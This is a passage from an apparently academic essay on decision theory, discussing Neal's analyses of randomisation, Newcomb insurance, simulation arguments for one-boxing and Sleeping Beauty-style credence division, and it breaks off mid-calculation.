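Randomising can also break Neal's condition (k), under which a player's credence that the forecast is correct is R given either act. In his example, every player randomises. Half take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which probability each player uses, and forecasts one-boxing for those who use 0.8 and two-boxing for those who use 0.2. It is then right about 80% of the players who take one box and 80% of those who take two, so it has accuracy by act, with R = 0.8.

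A player who has settled on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Her credence that the forecast is right is therefore 1 if she takes one box and 0 if she takes two. Neither figure is R, but their average, weighted by her chances of each act, is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8.

Neal's weaker condition, (k'), applies only to this average. Under (k'), a player's overall credence in a correct forecast should stay at R whatever she knows, including any probability she has settled on. The player in the example, with p = 1 and q = 0.8, satisfies this condition.

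Condition (k') does not supply the credences that EDT needs. This player is certain that the million is there whether she takes one box or both, so her decision to randomise has the same effect as the tickle in the smoking case. If she now reconsiders, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. But if she foresees that she will reconsider, she should doubt that she is one of the people who take one box with probability 0.8.

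Oddly, the condition also requires a predictor with a fixed overall accuracy to know more about people who randomise a little than about people who simply choose. Suppose that R is 0.9 and that the player's act is independent of the forecast. If she is certain to take one box, p should be 0.9. If she will take one box with probability 0.95, p has to rise to about 0.944, and if that probability is 0.9, p has to be 1. If players randomise more evenly than this, the predictor cannot maintain an accuracy of 0.9.

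### What the predictor does about randomisers

A game that lets people randomise needs a rule for how the predictor treats those who do, and an agent's beliefs about her own outcomes should depend on that rule.

One option is to let the predictor foresee the result of the random process. Plommer argues that Death must foresee it. Otherwise anyone could get an even chance of escape by tossing a fair coin, which would defeat the point of the story. If Death does foresee the result, the man should remain 0.9 confident that Death is right, whether he stays or leaves, and whether or not a coin decides it. His p still depends on q as it did before he thought of randomising.

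He might wonder whether he could escape by changing the odds at the last moment. Plommer answers this for a perfect predictor, assuming that raising the probability of an act never stops the random process from producing it. Suppose the man will stay with probability 0.6. If he had used 0.7 instead, he would have acted differently, and so escaped, in only a tenth of the possibilities he considers, weighted by credence. A larger change would have helped more, so the best alternative to any mixed strategy is to pick one city for certain.

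How a predictor could foresee the result depends on how the player randomises. Neal imagines a player who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result seems random to her until she does the sum, but anyone who knows her number can work it out in advance. To foresee a coin toss, the predictor would have to model the coin and the room as well as the player.

Under a different rule, the predictor is unreliable about agents who randomise. Ahmed uses this rule in a story that Lu discusses in *On Dicing with Death*. A merchant in Damascus offers the man, for a small fee, a coin that even Death cannot predict. Suppose survival is worth 100, the fee subtracts 1, and the journey makes no difference. Death's reliability is 0.9 if the man chooses a city himself and 0.5 if he tosses the coin. The 0.5 does not depend on his p, because a fair coin has an even chance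 of matching any forecast.

The coin is therefore worth 49. CDT values staying at 100(1 − p) and leaving at 100p. These average 50, so at least one city is always worth more than the coin, and CDT never recommends paying the fee. EDT values each city at 10 and recommends paying. Ahmed regards this as a counterexample to CDT. Lu replies that Death's powers are hard to reconcile with such a coin, and that once we explain how Death predicts, it is no longer clear that the man should buy it. Even so, CDT has the uncomfortable implication that a man who is 0.1 confident of surviving should refuse to pay 1 for an even chance.

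Nozick avoided the question by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomise. If she thinks it is good at detecting this, then given that she randomises, she should be confident that the box is empty. Choosing by tossing a fair coin is then worth about $500 to her. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to one that leaves the box empty if the player uses logarithms while deliberating.

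The rule has a purpose in some games. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a predictor called the Frustrater, which divides $100 between two opaque boxes. If it expects the agent to take one box, it puts all the money in the other. If it expects her to take an envelope containing $40, it puts $50 in each box. They hold that she should take the envelope, although the two boxes have an average CDT value of $50. But a fair coin that the Frustrater could not foresee would also bring her $50 on average, so the case for the envelope depends on her being unable to randomise or being penalised for it. As Neal notes, Spencer and Wells assume one or the other.

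Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, has the predictor fill the box with the player's own probability. If she will take one box with probability q, the million is there with probability q, independently of which act she ends up doing. Her expected payoff is then

1,000,000q² + 1,001,000q(1 − q) + 1,000(1 − q)² = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1, so the usual argument for one-boxing survives, and so does the dominance argument for two-boxing.

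Under Aaronson's rule, a player who knows her own probability should set p equal to q. She should then expect the predictor's reliability to vary with q. It is right with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 1 for someone certain of her act, 0.82 for someone who takes one box with probability 0.9, and 0.5 for someone who tosses a fair coin. Aaronson says the predictor does not need to be right every time, and for his purposes it doesn't. But the same rule would make mixed strategies work in Death in Damascus. A man who stays with probability 0.55 would be 0.55 confident that Death is in Damascus, so both cities and his mixed strategy would be worth 45. Death would be right about him only 50.5% of the time.

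Neal also considers changing what counts as a correct forecast. If an observer can tell what probability a player used, a forecast of one-boxing could count as correct whenever that probability is at least one half. By this standard, the predictor in Neal's example is right about everyone, but a player can no longer learn from its record how often people who took one box found the million.

### Newcomb insurance

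These rules assume that we can tell who is randomising. Neal uses a game of Ahmed's to argue that we cannot always tell, because following CDT can itself amount to randomising.

Newcomb insurance is a game with two stages. At stage 1, the player takes one box or two. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. At stage 2, before anyone opens the box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair when the predictor's reliability, R, is 0.75, but in this game R is higher.

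In Ahmed's version the transparent box is empty. Neal also considers versions where it holds an amount b, which makes stage 1 more like the original problem. The totals in dollars are as follows.

| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet it was right | 25 + b | 25 + b |
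| Two boxes, bet it was wrong | 175 + b | −25 + b |

The game is called insurance because, in the two middle rows, the bet exactly offsets the forecast's effect on the opaque box.

Whatever the forecast was, two-boxing and betting that it was wrong pays 50 + b more than one-boxing and betting that it was right. One-boxing and betting that it was wrong also pays 50 − b more than two-boxing and betting that it was right. So if b is less than 50, each plan that bets on the predictor is dominated by one that bets against it, and a player who chooses a whole plan by CDT will never bet on the predictor.

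Suppose that R is 0.8 and she has already taken her boxes. Betting that the forecast was right is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = $5, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$5. Under both CDT and EDT, she should bet that it was right, whichever boxes she took. So if she makes her choices one at a time, she ends up with a dominated plan.

Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, explains how such conflicts arise. CDT ignores what an act indicates about things it does not cause, but once the agent has acted, the act is part of her evidence for later decisions. At stage 2, the player treats having taken one box as evidence of what the predictor forecast. Under CDT, she could not count this evidence in favour of any plan that included taking one box when she was choosing a plan.

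If she foresees at stage 1 that she will bet on the predictor, her choice of boxes depends on p. In Ahmed's version, one-boxing is worth 200p − 75 and two-boxing is worth 25, so one-boxing is better if p is above one half. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, p rises and one-boxing looks even better. If she starts with p below one half, the same process makes her surer of two-boxing. Neal doubts that either outcome is stable, because a thoughtful player might notice that her first impression had determined her choice and think again.

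EDT does not have this conflict. At R = 0.8 and b = 0, the four plans have expected values under EDT of $85, $75, $25 and $15, in the order of the table. EDT recommends taking one box and betting on the predictor, and it still recommends that bet at stage 2. This plan is dominated, but EDT does not forbid dominated plans.

### Whether the player could have done better

Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they would have won another $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor had forecast. Ahmed uses the insurance game to make the same complaint about CDT. A follower of CDT who takes one box and bets on the predictor would have had $50 more if she had done the opposite at both stages. Ahmed accepts that the same is true of a follower of EDT, but argues that a complaint that applies to both theories is no reason to prefer CDT.

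Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that the two complaints are different. A player at stage 1 controls which boxes she takes but not how she will bet later, so she should treat the later bet like another person's act. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may each do the best they can and still end up with less than they could have had together. That does not show that either chose badly. In the original Newcomb problem, by contrast, the one-boxer could have got the extra $1,000 by a single act open to her.

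This seems a good answer to Ahmed's argument, but it has a drawback. Nothing relevant happens between the two stages, and the player's aims stay the same, yet CDT recommends something different if she makes both choices at once. Schwarz admits that this looks strange, but he accepts it because a player who makes both choices at once controls more than one who makes them one at a time.

Being able to commit to a plan can leave a player who follows CDT worse off. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of tossing a fair coin at stage 1, with a predictor that foresees choices perfectly but cannot foresee the coin. If the player could commit to a plan, CDT would let her settle only on tossing the coin and betting that the forecast was wrong. This plan pays an average of $125 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and $25 if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor can only guess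 how the coin will land, so she expects $75. If she instead makes her choices one at a time, she can settle on one-boxing, bet that the forecast was right, and expect $125, because the predictor foresees that she will one-box and fills the box.

### A button and a timer

Neal considers a player who uses CDT to choose a whole plan, expecting that she will carry it out. She can take one box or two, and under either plan she bets that the forecast was wrong. Neither plan is stable. If she expects to take one box, she thinks the predictor probably forecast this, so taking two looks better, and the reverse holds if she expects to take two.

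She might toss a coin, but suppose the rules forbid randomising, even in her head. To find out how she would decide, Neal gives her a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A timer runs for ten hours, and her choice is whatever the display shows when the timer reaches zero. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but she cannot tell exactly when the time will run out.

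Let b be 20 and R be 0.8. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong is worth $75 whatever the forecast was. Taking two boxes and making the same bet is worth 195p − 5(1 − p), or 200p − 5. The plans are equally good when p is 0.4. Neal's general formulas for this point are

p* = 1/2 − b/200

q* = (R − 1/2 − b/200) / (2(R − 1/2))

With these figures, q* is 1/3.

Suppose the display shows "1" and she is 0.5 confident that she will take one box. Her p is also 0.5, so two boxes are worth $95 to her and she presses the button. Her q falls because she has just seen herself switch the display to "2". If it falls to 0.2, her p is 0.32, two boxes are worth only $59, and she presses again. As she notices this pattern, her credences settle close to q* and p*, and the display shows "1" about a third of the time. Because she doesn't know when the timer will stop, her final choice is random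 from her point of view, with a one-third chance that she takes one box.

Neal concludes that forbidding randomisation here amounts to forbidding CDT, because the player never decided to randomise and only did what looked best at each moment.

The conflict with R then returns. If nobody can foresee what the display will show at the end, her choice is independent of the forecast, and the predictor is right with probability (0.4 × 1/3) + (0.6 × 2/3), or about 0.53. It can be right with probability 0.8 only if p is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, but she is indifferent only when p is 0.4.

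Changing b does not fix the problem. When R is 0.8, p* is low enough only if b is at least 60, and for any R above 0.75, b must be more than 50. But when b is more than 50, each one-box plan is dominated by a two-box plan that makes the opposite bet, so CDT recommends two boxes and she has no reason to waver. For p* to be high enough, b would have to be negative.

So when b is between 0 and 50, R can apply to her only if the predictor foresees the final state of the display. Neal thinks a predictor could never do this by sorting people into categories, because when she presses the button may depend on a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. The predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, which raises separate questions about what she should believe. He concludes that the game cannot be set up by ordinary means.

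### How far Neal's conclusion reaches

The calculation is sound for a player who wavers like this until an unpredictable moment. She cannot believe both that her final choice is independent of the forecast and that the predictor is 80% reliable about her. If someone tells her that the predictor has been right 80% of the time, she should conclude that this record comes mostly from predicting other kinds of people, or that the predictor can foresee more than she thought.

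It is less clear that the game must contain such players. The player with the button compares only plans that bet against the predictor, although she knows that R is above 0.75 and that she will prefer to bet on the predictor when the time comes. If she took this into account, she would have two stable choices at stage 1 and could settle on either. Ahmed's complaint is about players who do. Neal replies that many people will use an unstable method, and that a game meant to test CDT cannot leave them out. But a predictor with a good record for players who think ahead would be enough for Ahmed's argument, and the button-and-timer story does not rule out producing one by ordinary methods.

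Even players who waver may be more predictable than Neal allows. Their final choice is random because Neal added an unknown stopping time to the game. Without it, a tired player might stop when both plans looked equally good and take whichever she happened to favour. Neal says that in the standard problem an indifferent player can choose arbitrarily, influenced by some unconscious bias. Such biases might well differ between groups of people, as he says almost every human trait does, and a predictor could then use them. Whether they are strong enough to make the predictor right more than 75% of the time is an empirical question.

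Ahmed may also not mind if the game is impossible in practice, since he calls Newcomb's problem itself science fiction and still uses it to test decision theories. Neal's conclusion is most persuasive to people who share his view that a theory should be judged mainly by cases that could happen.

Neal asks whether his argument extends to a case from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box it predicted she would not buy. At least one box therefore contains money, so under CDT at least one has an expected value of $1.50 or more, and she buys it. If the seller is right more than two thirds of the time, she loses money on average.

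The calculation about independence carries over. If the buyer wavers between the boxes until an unpredictable moment and is equally likely to end up with either, she has at least an even chance of finding $3 and gains at least 50 cents on average. The seller can profit only by foreseeing how her indecision will end, but he may not need a simulation to do that. If most people who can't decide take the box on the left, a seller who has noticed this can leave that box empty, and a buyer who unknowingly shares the habit will lose her dollar.

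## Whether the agent may be the predictor's simulation

A predictor would probably have to reproduce a wavering player's thinking in detail to foresee what she will choose. If it did, she would have a new reason to be unsure about her own outcomes, because the thoughts she is having might be part of the prediction.

### The argument and its history

The argument has four steps.

1. A predictor can be right about almost everyone in Newcomb's problem only if it runs a detailed simulation of each player's thoughts.
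2. A simulation that detailed would itself be conscious.
3. It could not tell from its own experience whether it was the simulation or the original person.
4. The agent cannot tell either, so she should divide her credence between being the original and being the simulation.

If she is the simulation, she chooses before the predictor prepares the box, and her choice causes the predictor to put the million in or leave it out. She can then take one box because of what that choice causes, without supposing that an act can change the past.

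Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls that twenty years earlier he wrote a paper on this idea, and the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson published the idea on his blog in November 2005, and a blogger called "Count Iblis" did so a month later. Neal credits both with thinking of it independently.

Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. To show how much a predictor would need to know, he imagines a player whose mind wanders to a counsellor at a childhood summer camp. The player counts the letters in a few words connected with the memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Any memory could affect the choice this way, so Aaronson calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can make it reliably can predict everything else about you too. He repeated the argument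 in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he calls it the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

Neal's 2006 version explicitly assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. It also explicitly assumes that the simulated player has some sympathy for the real one, or that the player meant to give the money to charity anyway. Neal also uses the argument to answer the story of a friend who can see into the boxes and would advise taking both. If the player is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box. This reply works only if the friend is also unsure whether he is simulated, because a friend who knew he was looking into the real box would still advise taking both.

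### What "I take one box" means with two deciders

Neal gives a fuller analysis in the 2026 paper. Let A1 and A2 be the events that the real player takes one box or two. Let S1 and S2 be the events that the simulated player does so, which are also the two possible forecasts. W is the event that "I", the one now deliberating, am the real player. An agent who does not know whether W is true cannot choose between A1 and A2 as such. She chooses between

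D1 ("I take one box") = (W and A1) or (not W and S1)

D2 ("I take two boxes") = (W and A2) or (not W and S2)

Suppose the agent wants the real player to have as much money as possible, whether she is the real player or the simulation. The real player then receives the following amounts.

| | I am real, simulation takes one | I am real, simulation takes two | I am the simulation, real player takes one | I am the simulation, real player takes two |
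|---|---|---|---|---|
| I take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| I take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Each column is a causal hypothesis. In the two familiar ones on the left, two-boxing is better by $1,000. In the two on the right, the contents of the opaque box depend on what the agent does now. She could rule these out if she knew that she was real, but if she may be the simulation, she has to consider them, and two-boxing no longer dominates.

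Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. The gain from one-boxing is the same in both columns on the left, and the same in both on the right, so its CDT value exceeds that of two-boxing by

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000

When s is one half, the difference is $499,500. It is zero when s is 1/1001, about a tenth of one per cent, and CDT recommends one box for any higher credence. Neither R nor p appears in the formula. She doesn't need to know how likely the other decider is to take one box, because that does not affect how much her own act adds.

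For EDT, the other decider's act does matter. Suppose that s is one half and that she is R confident that the other decider does the same as she does. If both take one box, the real player gets $1,000,000, and if both take two, $1,000. If they differ, the real player gets $1,001,000 when the simulation is the one-boxer and nothing when the simulation is the two-boxer. She is equally likely to be either of them, so when they differ each act is worth $500,500 on average. Therefore

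EDT value of one-boxing = 1,000,000R + 500,500(1 − R)

EDT value of two-boxing = 1,000R + 500,500(1 − R)

The terms for disagreement cancel, and the difference is 999,000R, so EDT now favours one box for any R above zero. For any value of s, the difference is 999,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R)(2s − 1). If the agent is certain that she is real, s is 0 and the difference is 2,000,000R − 1,001,000, which gives the old threshold of 0.5005.

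The EDT calculation treats the two deciders as interchangeable, so the agent must be R confident that their acts match, whether she conditions on the real player's act or the simulation's. Jeffrey's point about adopting both kinds of figure applies here, because if R is below 1, she can meet both conditions exactly only while she considers one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely. With R at 0.9999 and an agent 0.99 confident that she will one-box, correcting for this makes a difference of only a few dollars, so the result doesn't depend on it.

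When R is close to 1, the EDT difference is about twice the CDT difference. Neal explains this by the fact that there are two deciders, the real player and the simulation. CDT counts only the effect of one decider's act, which is worth $499,500 on average. If both take one box instead of two, the real player gains $999,000. EDT also counts the effect of the other decider's act, to the extent that the agent's own act is evidence of what the other does.

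### Whether accurate prediction needs a simulation

A predictor that sorts people into categories can improve by adding categories, but a detailed description of one person's brain will not closely match any earlier player's. Neal argues that to use such a description, the predictor would have to know how brains work and calculate what this particular brain will do. It would also have to simulate the room, because a player's choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks only this method could reach an R of about 0.9999.

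Readers of Aaronson's post challenged this step. One objected that the predictor has to forecast only a choice between two acts, which a small part of the brain might settle. Aaronson answered that a player could base the choice on any feeling or memory she liked, so the predictor must be able to predict those too. Another reader doubted that people have this freedom, because their computing power is limited. Aaronson then claimed more narrowly that the predictor must reproduce whatever the choice might depend on, and must create another instance of the player at least at the moment of choosing.

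Even this may be too strong for most players. As the first of these readers added later, if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted it. People who have long been committed to one-boxing or two-boxing are easy to predict without a simulation. The argument for simulation is strongest for people who might change their minds because of a passing thought. A predictor could simulate only those people and still be right about nearly everyone. A player who knew this would have to consider how likely she was to change her mind before deciding how likely she was to be a simulation.

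But the break-even credence is so low that such doubts need not change her choice. Suppose she is only 1% confident that the predictor simulates people like her, and she divides this equally between being the original and being the simulation. Then s is 0.005, and CDT still favours one-boxing by $4,005. Neal sets aside players who merely suspect a simulation, but his formula also applies to them. CDT favours two-boxing only if the player is at least 99.8% confident that there is no simulation of her.

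Physics may prevent the simulation from being perfect. According to quantum theory, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Measuring the coarser features of a brain might be enough, but Neal regards this as an open empirical question. He guesses that a simulation could in principle be conscious and very like the player, but that for some players it would often make a different choice from theirs. The simulation also has to finish before the real player starts to deliberate, so the computer would have to run faster than her brain, or the predictor would have to slow her down, for example with a strong gravitational field.

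These difficulties disappear if the player is an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. Engineers design such computers so that their states can be copied exactly. If the program's surroundings are artificial too, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and predict the player's choice perfectly. Neal treats this as a different problem from the standard one about people, and is unsure that the correct choice is the same. He asks whether two computers running the same program with the same inputs would produce two conscious beings or one. A single computer may perform every operation twice to catch hardware errors, and few people would say this doubles the number of minds. If two separate machines also produce only one mind, there aren't two minds for the agent to divide her credence between.

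### Whether the agent could be the simulation

Functionalism implies that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious, but many philosophers reject functionalism. Some think there could be "zombies", beings that behave exactly as conscious people do but experience nothing. If the simulation is a zombie, an agent who knows that she is conscious knows that she is not the simulation. Her s is then 0, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes, as she should when the prediction is made from categories.

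The zombie simulation goes through the same steps as the agent, including "I am conscious, so I am real", and also chooses two boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty. This does not refute the agent's reply, since her premise is true and the zombie's is false. But it does mean that only her experience, not the reasoning that convinces her, can distinguish her from the simulation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest that whether the agent should identify with something may depend only on how it functions or behaves. If so, and if she believes that the prediction will match her act exactly, she might treat the prediction as a copy of herself. This would extend the argument to predictors that don't use simulations, but it requires counting a matching output as matching behaviour. A slip of paper that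 reads "one box" may match her act, but it isn't deliberating. She has good evidence that she is deliberating, so she can rule out being the slip.

The claim that the simulation could not identify itself has better support, because the predictor's accuracy partly depends on it. Suppose the simulation of a player who follows CDT noticed a flaw in its surroundings and realised it was a simulation. It would take one box to get the million for the real player, who would see no flaw and take both. The predictor would then be wrong about every such player, so a predictor that is almost always right about CDT players must be running simulations that do not discover what they are.

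### Whether the simulation would care about the real player

The payoff table assumes that the agent wants the real player to have the money even if she herself is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, the two columns on the right are worth nothing to her whatever she does, because the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once it has chosen. One-boxing then loses her $1,000 if she is real and makes no difference if she is the simulation. If she thinks the two equally likely, CDT favours two-boxing by an expected $500.

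Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who never knows that she is not the real player, and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that a person changes from one minute to the next, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future. But many people think they care about their future selves because those selves will develop from them and keep their bodies and memories, and the real player does not develop from the simulation. Such selfishness may be unattractive, but decision theorists don't usually tell people what to value.

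Still, the agent needs very little sympathy for the real player. Suppose that a dollar for the real player is worth a fraction k of a dollar to the agent if she is the simulation. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, CDT favours one box when 1,000,000k is greater than 1,000, or k is above 0.001. Caring one five-hundredth as much about the real player as about herself is therefore enough. An agent who plans to give the money to charity needs no sympathy, because the charity benefits equally whether she is the simulation or the real player.

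### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

In the usual story, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, but an agent who may be the simulation doesn't know this. Neal requires that players in a genuine Newcomb problem believe they know everything about the setup except the forecast, and he accepts that a simulating predictor could violate this requirement.

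He thinks his conclusion holds whether or not the simulation case counts as a Newcomb problem. If it does, CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing in it. If it doesn't, there are no Newcomb problems with near-perfect prediction, because only simulation could produce them. Either way, defenders of EDT can't use the strong appeal of one-boxing against an almost infallible predictor as evidence that CDT is wrong.

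That inference depends on the claim that accurate prediction needs simulation. It also assumes that the appeal of one-boxing has something to do with simulation, which is probably not true for many one-boxers. They take one box because they expect to get a million that way and a thousand by taking two, however the predictor works. They can agree that a simulation would give them another reason to one-box and still think the first reason is enough.

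### Deterministic twins

Uncertainty about who she is does not always lead a CDT agent to cooperate with another agent whose choice matches hers. Consider two exact copies of a deterministic agent, in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. Because they are identical, they will make the same choice. Each gets $1,000,000 if both send and $1,000 if both keep.

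Neither copy can tell which of the two it is, but in either case sending costs it $1,000 and benefits only the other, so CDT recommends keeping the money. In the simulation argument, the simulated agent could help because both deciders wanted the same person to have the money, whereas here the copies want different things. And if one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one, each can tell which it is, though the hats may not affect their choices. Someone who finds keeping the $1,000 plainly irrational will conclude from these cases that CDT is mistaken, and that the simulation argument rescues it only where the agent might be a simulation that shares the real player's aims.

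A causal decision theorist can accept the result. Neal does so for ordinary prisoner's dilemmas between selfish strangers, and attributes the feeling that something is wrong to moral dislike of such selfishness. This explanation is weaker for exact copies. Each copy knows that both will end up with the same amount and that sending goes with the larger amount, so selfishness alone is enough to make it wish that it would send.

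Cooper and colleagues explore a different response, in which the agent believes her twin runs simulations of her and acts on the result. She might then be one of those simulations, in which case she would care about the original agent's interests and her sending would cause the twin to send. If she gives equal credence to being a simulation and being the original agent, the advantage of sending is $499,500, as before, so CDT recommends it. But the twins' story contains no such simulation. The other copy is choosing for its own benefit, and an agent who knows this has no evidence that she is the other copy's simulation.

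On some rival views, the agent doesn't need to believe that she may be the simulation, because one decision can settle both her own act and the simulation's. In functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses the output of a decision function that may also operate elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, by contrast, the agent can influence either the physical choice or the prediction, but not both. Neal thinks that functional decision theory is unnecessary in Newcomb's problem if the simulation is conscious, since causal decision theory then already recommends taking one box. He leaves open whether a simulation could be accurate enough for functional decision theory to apply but too crude to be conscious.

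### Three simulations

If one simulation is not fully reliable, the predictor might run several. Neal works through a case with three, in which the predictor fills the box if at least two take one box. He assumes that the real player and the three simulations each independently take one box with probability q.

The probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing is then

p = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

and the real player's expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − q). A small increase in q raises p at the rate 6q(1 − q), so the payoff is highest when

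6,000,000q(1 − q) = 1,000

The relevant solution is q = 0.99983, with an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08. The real player gains eight cents on average by not being certain to take one box.

An agent inside the game reaches the same figure. She is one of four deciders, so she is 1/4 confident that she is real and 3/4 confident that she is a simulation. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations split, which has probability 2q(1 − q). One-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

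(3/4) × 2q(1 − q) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

This is zero at q = 0.99983. Above that value it is negative, so she has a reason to lower q, and just below that value she has a reason to raise q. The mixed strategy is therefore a stable equilibrium. It also lets her randomise without making the predictor unreliable, because p and q are both so close to 1 that the predictor is right 99.98% of the time.

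Certainty of one-boxing, by contrast, is not ratifiable here. If she is sure that all the others take one box, her choice cannot change the majority if she is a simulation, so all that matters is the $1,000 she would gain by also taking the second box if she is real. Neal thinks the advantage of randomising refutes the idea that the real and simulated players are one person who must always make the same choice.

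The difference is also negative when q is below about 0.00017, and deliberation then takes the agent to q = 0. When everyone takes two boxes, a single simulation that takes one box cannot change the majority, so two-boxing is ratifiable and stable, although the real player gets only $1,000. A causal decision theorist who wants the better result needs something like Arntzenius's rule that an ideally rational agent is in the equilibrium with the highest value. She did not need this rule when there was only one simulation, because her choice determined the forecast whenever she was the simulation.

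### Newcomb insurance with a simulating predictor

In the insurance game, where a player takes her boxes and then bets on the forecast, CDT seemed to have no stable choice among whole plans. Neal finds that it has one if the predictor works by simulation. The player is equally likely to be the real player or the simulation, so she averages the real player's payoff from each plan across the two cases. Two-boxing and betting that the forecast was right is still dominated when the transparent box holds less than $50, but the other three plans are not.

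Neal lists five equilibria, counting certainty of any one of the three plans as an equilibrium. With $40 in the transparent box, they are:

| One box, bet right | One box, bet wrong | Two boxes, bet wrong | CDT value | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $125.00 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $75.00 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $15.00 | No |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | $99.50 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | $97.50 | No |

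The only ratifiable plan is to take one box and bet that the forecast was right. If the other decider also follows this plan, it is worth $125, compared with $100 for switching the bet and $70 for switching both choices. If the transparent box is empty, the two mixed equilibria become one, which is unstable and worth $87.50, so the player's only stable equilibrium is being certain that she will follow the ratifiable plan. If the transparent box contains some money, one mixed equilibrium is also stable, and Neal follows Arntzenius in preferring the equilibrium with the higher value. CDT then gives the same advice as EDT, and the player has no reason to change her mind when she bets.

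Another reason to set the stable mixture aside is that a player who trusts a nearly perfect predictor cannot believe it describes how she and the simulation choose. If they drew independently with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, they would take the same number of boxes only 54.5% of the time.

Neal is not sure that anyone should rely on this version of the game. If a player can waver while deliberating, a tiny error in the simulation may grow until she and the simulation choose differently. This matters less for a player who settles quickly on the ratifiable plan, since an error has little chance to grow. For a player who wavers, the simulation would have to be so accurate that, as Neal suggests, it might not be a separate being from her.

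## Dividing credence among copies of the agent

An agent who knows that the predictor has run exactly one simulation of her can give equal credence to being the original and being the simulation. But a predictor that is right only 75% of the time might simulate some players and guess about the rest. An agent facing this predictor does not know whether a simulation of her exists, and philosophers disagree about how confident she should be that she is a simulation.

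### Sleeping Beauty

The disagreement is best known from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, on Monday and Tuesday. After each awakening they put her back to sleep and erase her memory of it, so she cannot tell one awakening from another. Beauty knows all of this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

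"Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives the standard argument for each. Halfers point out that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing new, since she already knew she would wake at least once. Thirders point out that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

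Adam Elga, who brought the problem to wide attention in 2000, argued for 1/3 without appealing to repetition. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads. David Lewis defended the halfer answer and held that Beauty should become 2/3 confident of heads if she learns that it is Monday.

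Each answer comes from a general method. Halfing keeps the probability that each course of events had in advance and divides it equally among the awakenings in that course. Thirding gives a course of events more credence the more awakenings it contains.

### A predictor that sometimes guesses

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor for which this matters. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. It is right half the time on heads and always on tails, so its reliability R is 0.75. The player decides once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, as Beauty wakes once or twice.

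| What the agent may be | Credence by halfing | Credence by thirding |
|---|---|---|
| The original, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The original, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one box on either method, because it does so whenever the agent's credence that she is the simulation is above about a tenth of one per cent. The two methods disagree only when the sure sum is a large fraction of the uncertain one. The following calculation from Cooper and colleagues' set-up shows where. Let b be the amount in the transparent box and M the prize that the opaque box may hold, and suppose as before that the agent wants the original player to have the money. One-boxing gains M if she is the simulation and loses b if she is the original. CDT therefore recommends one box when

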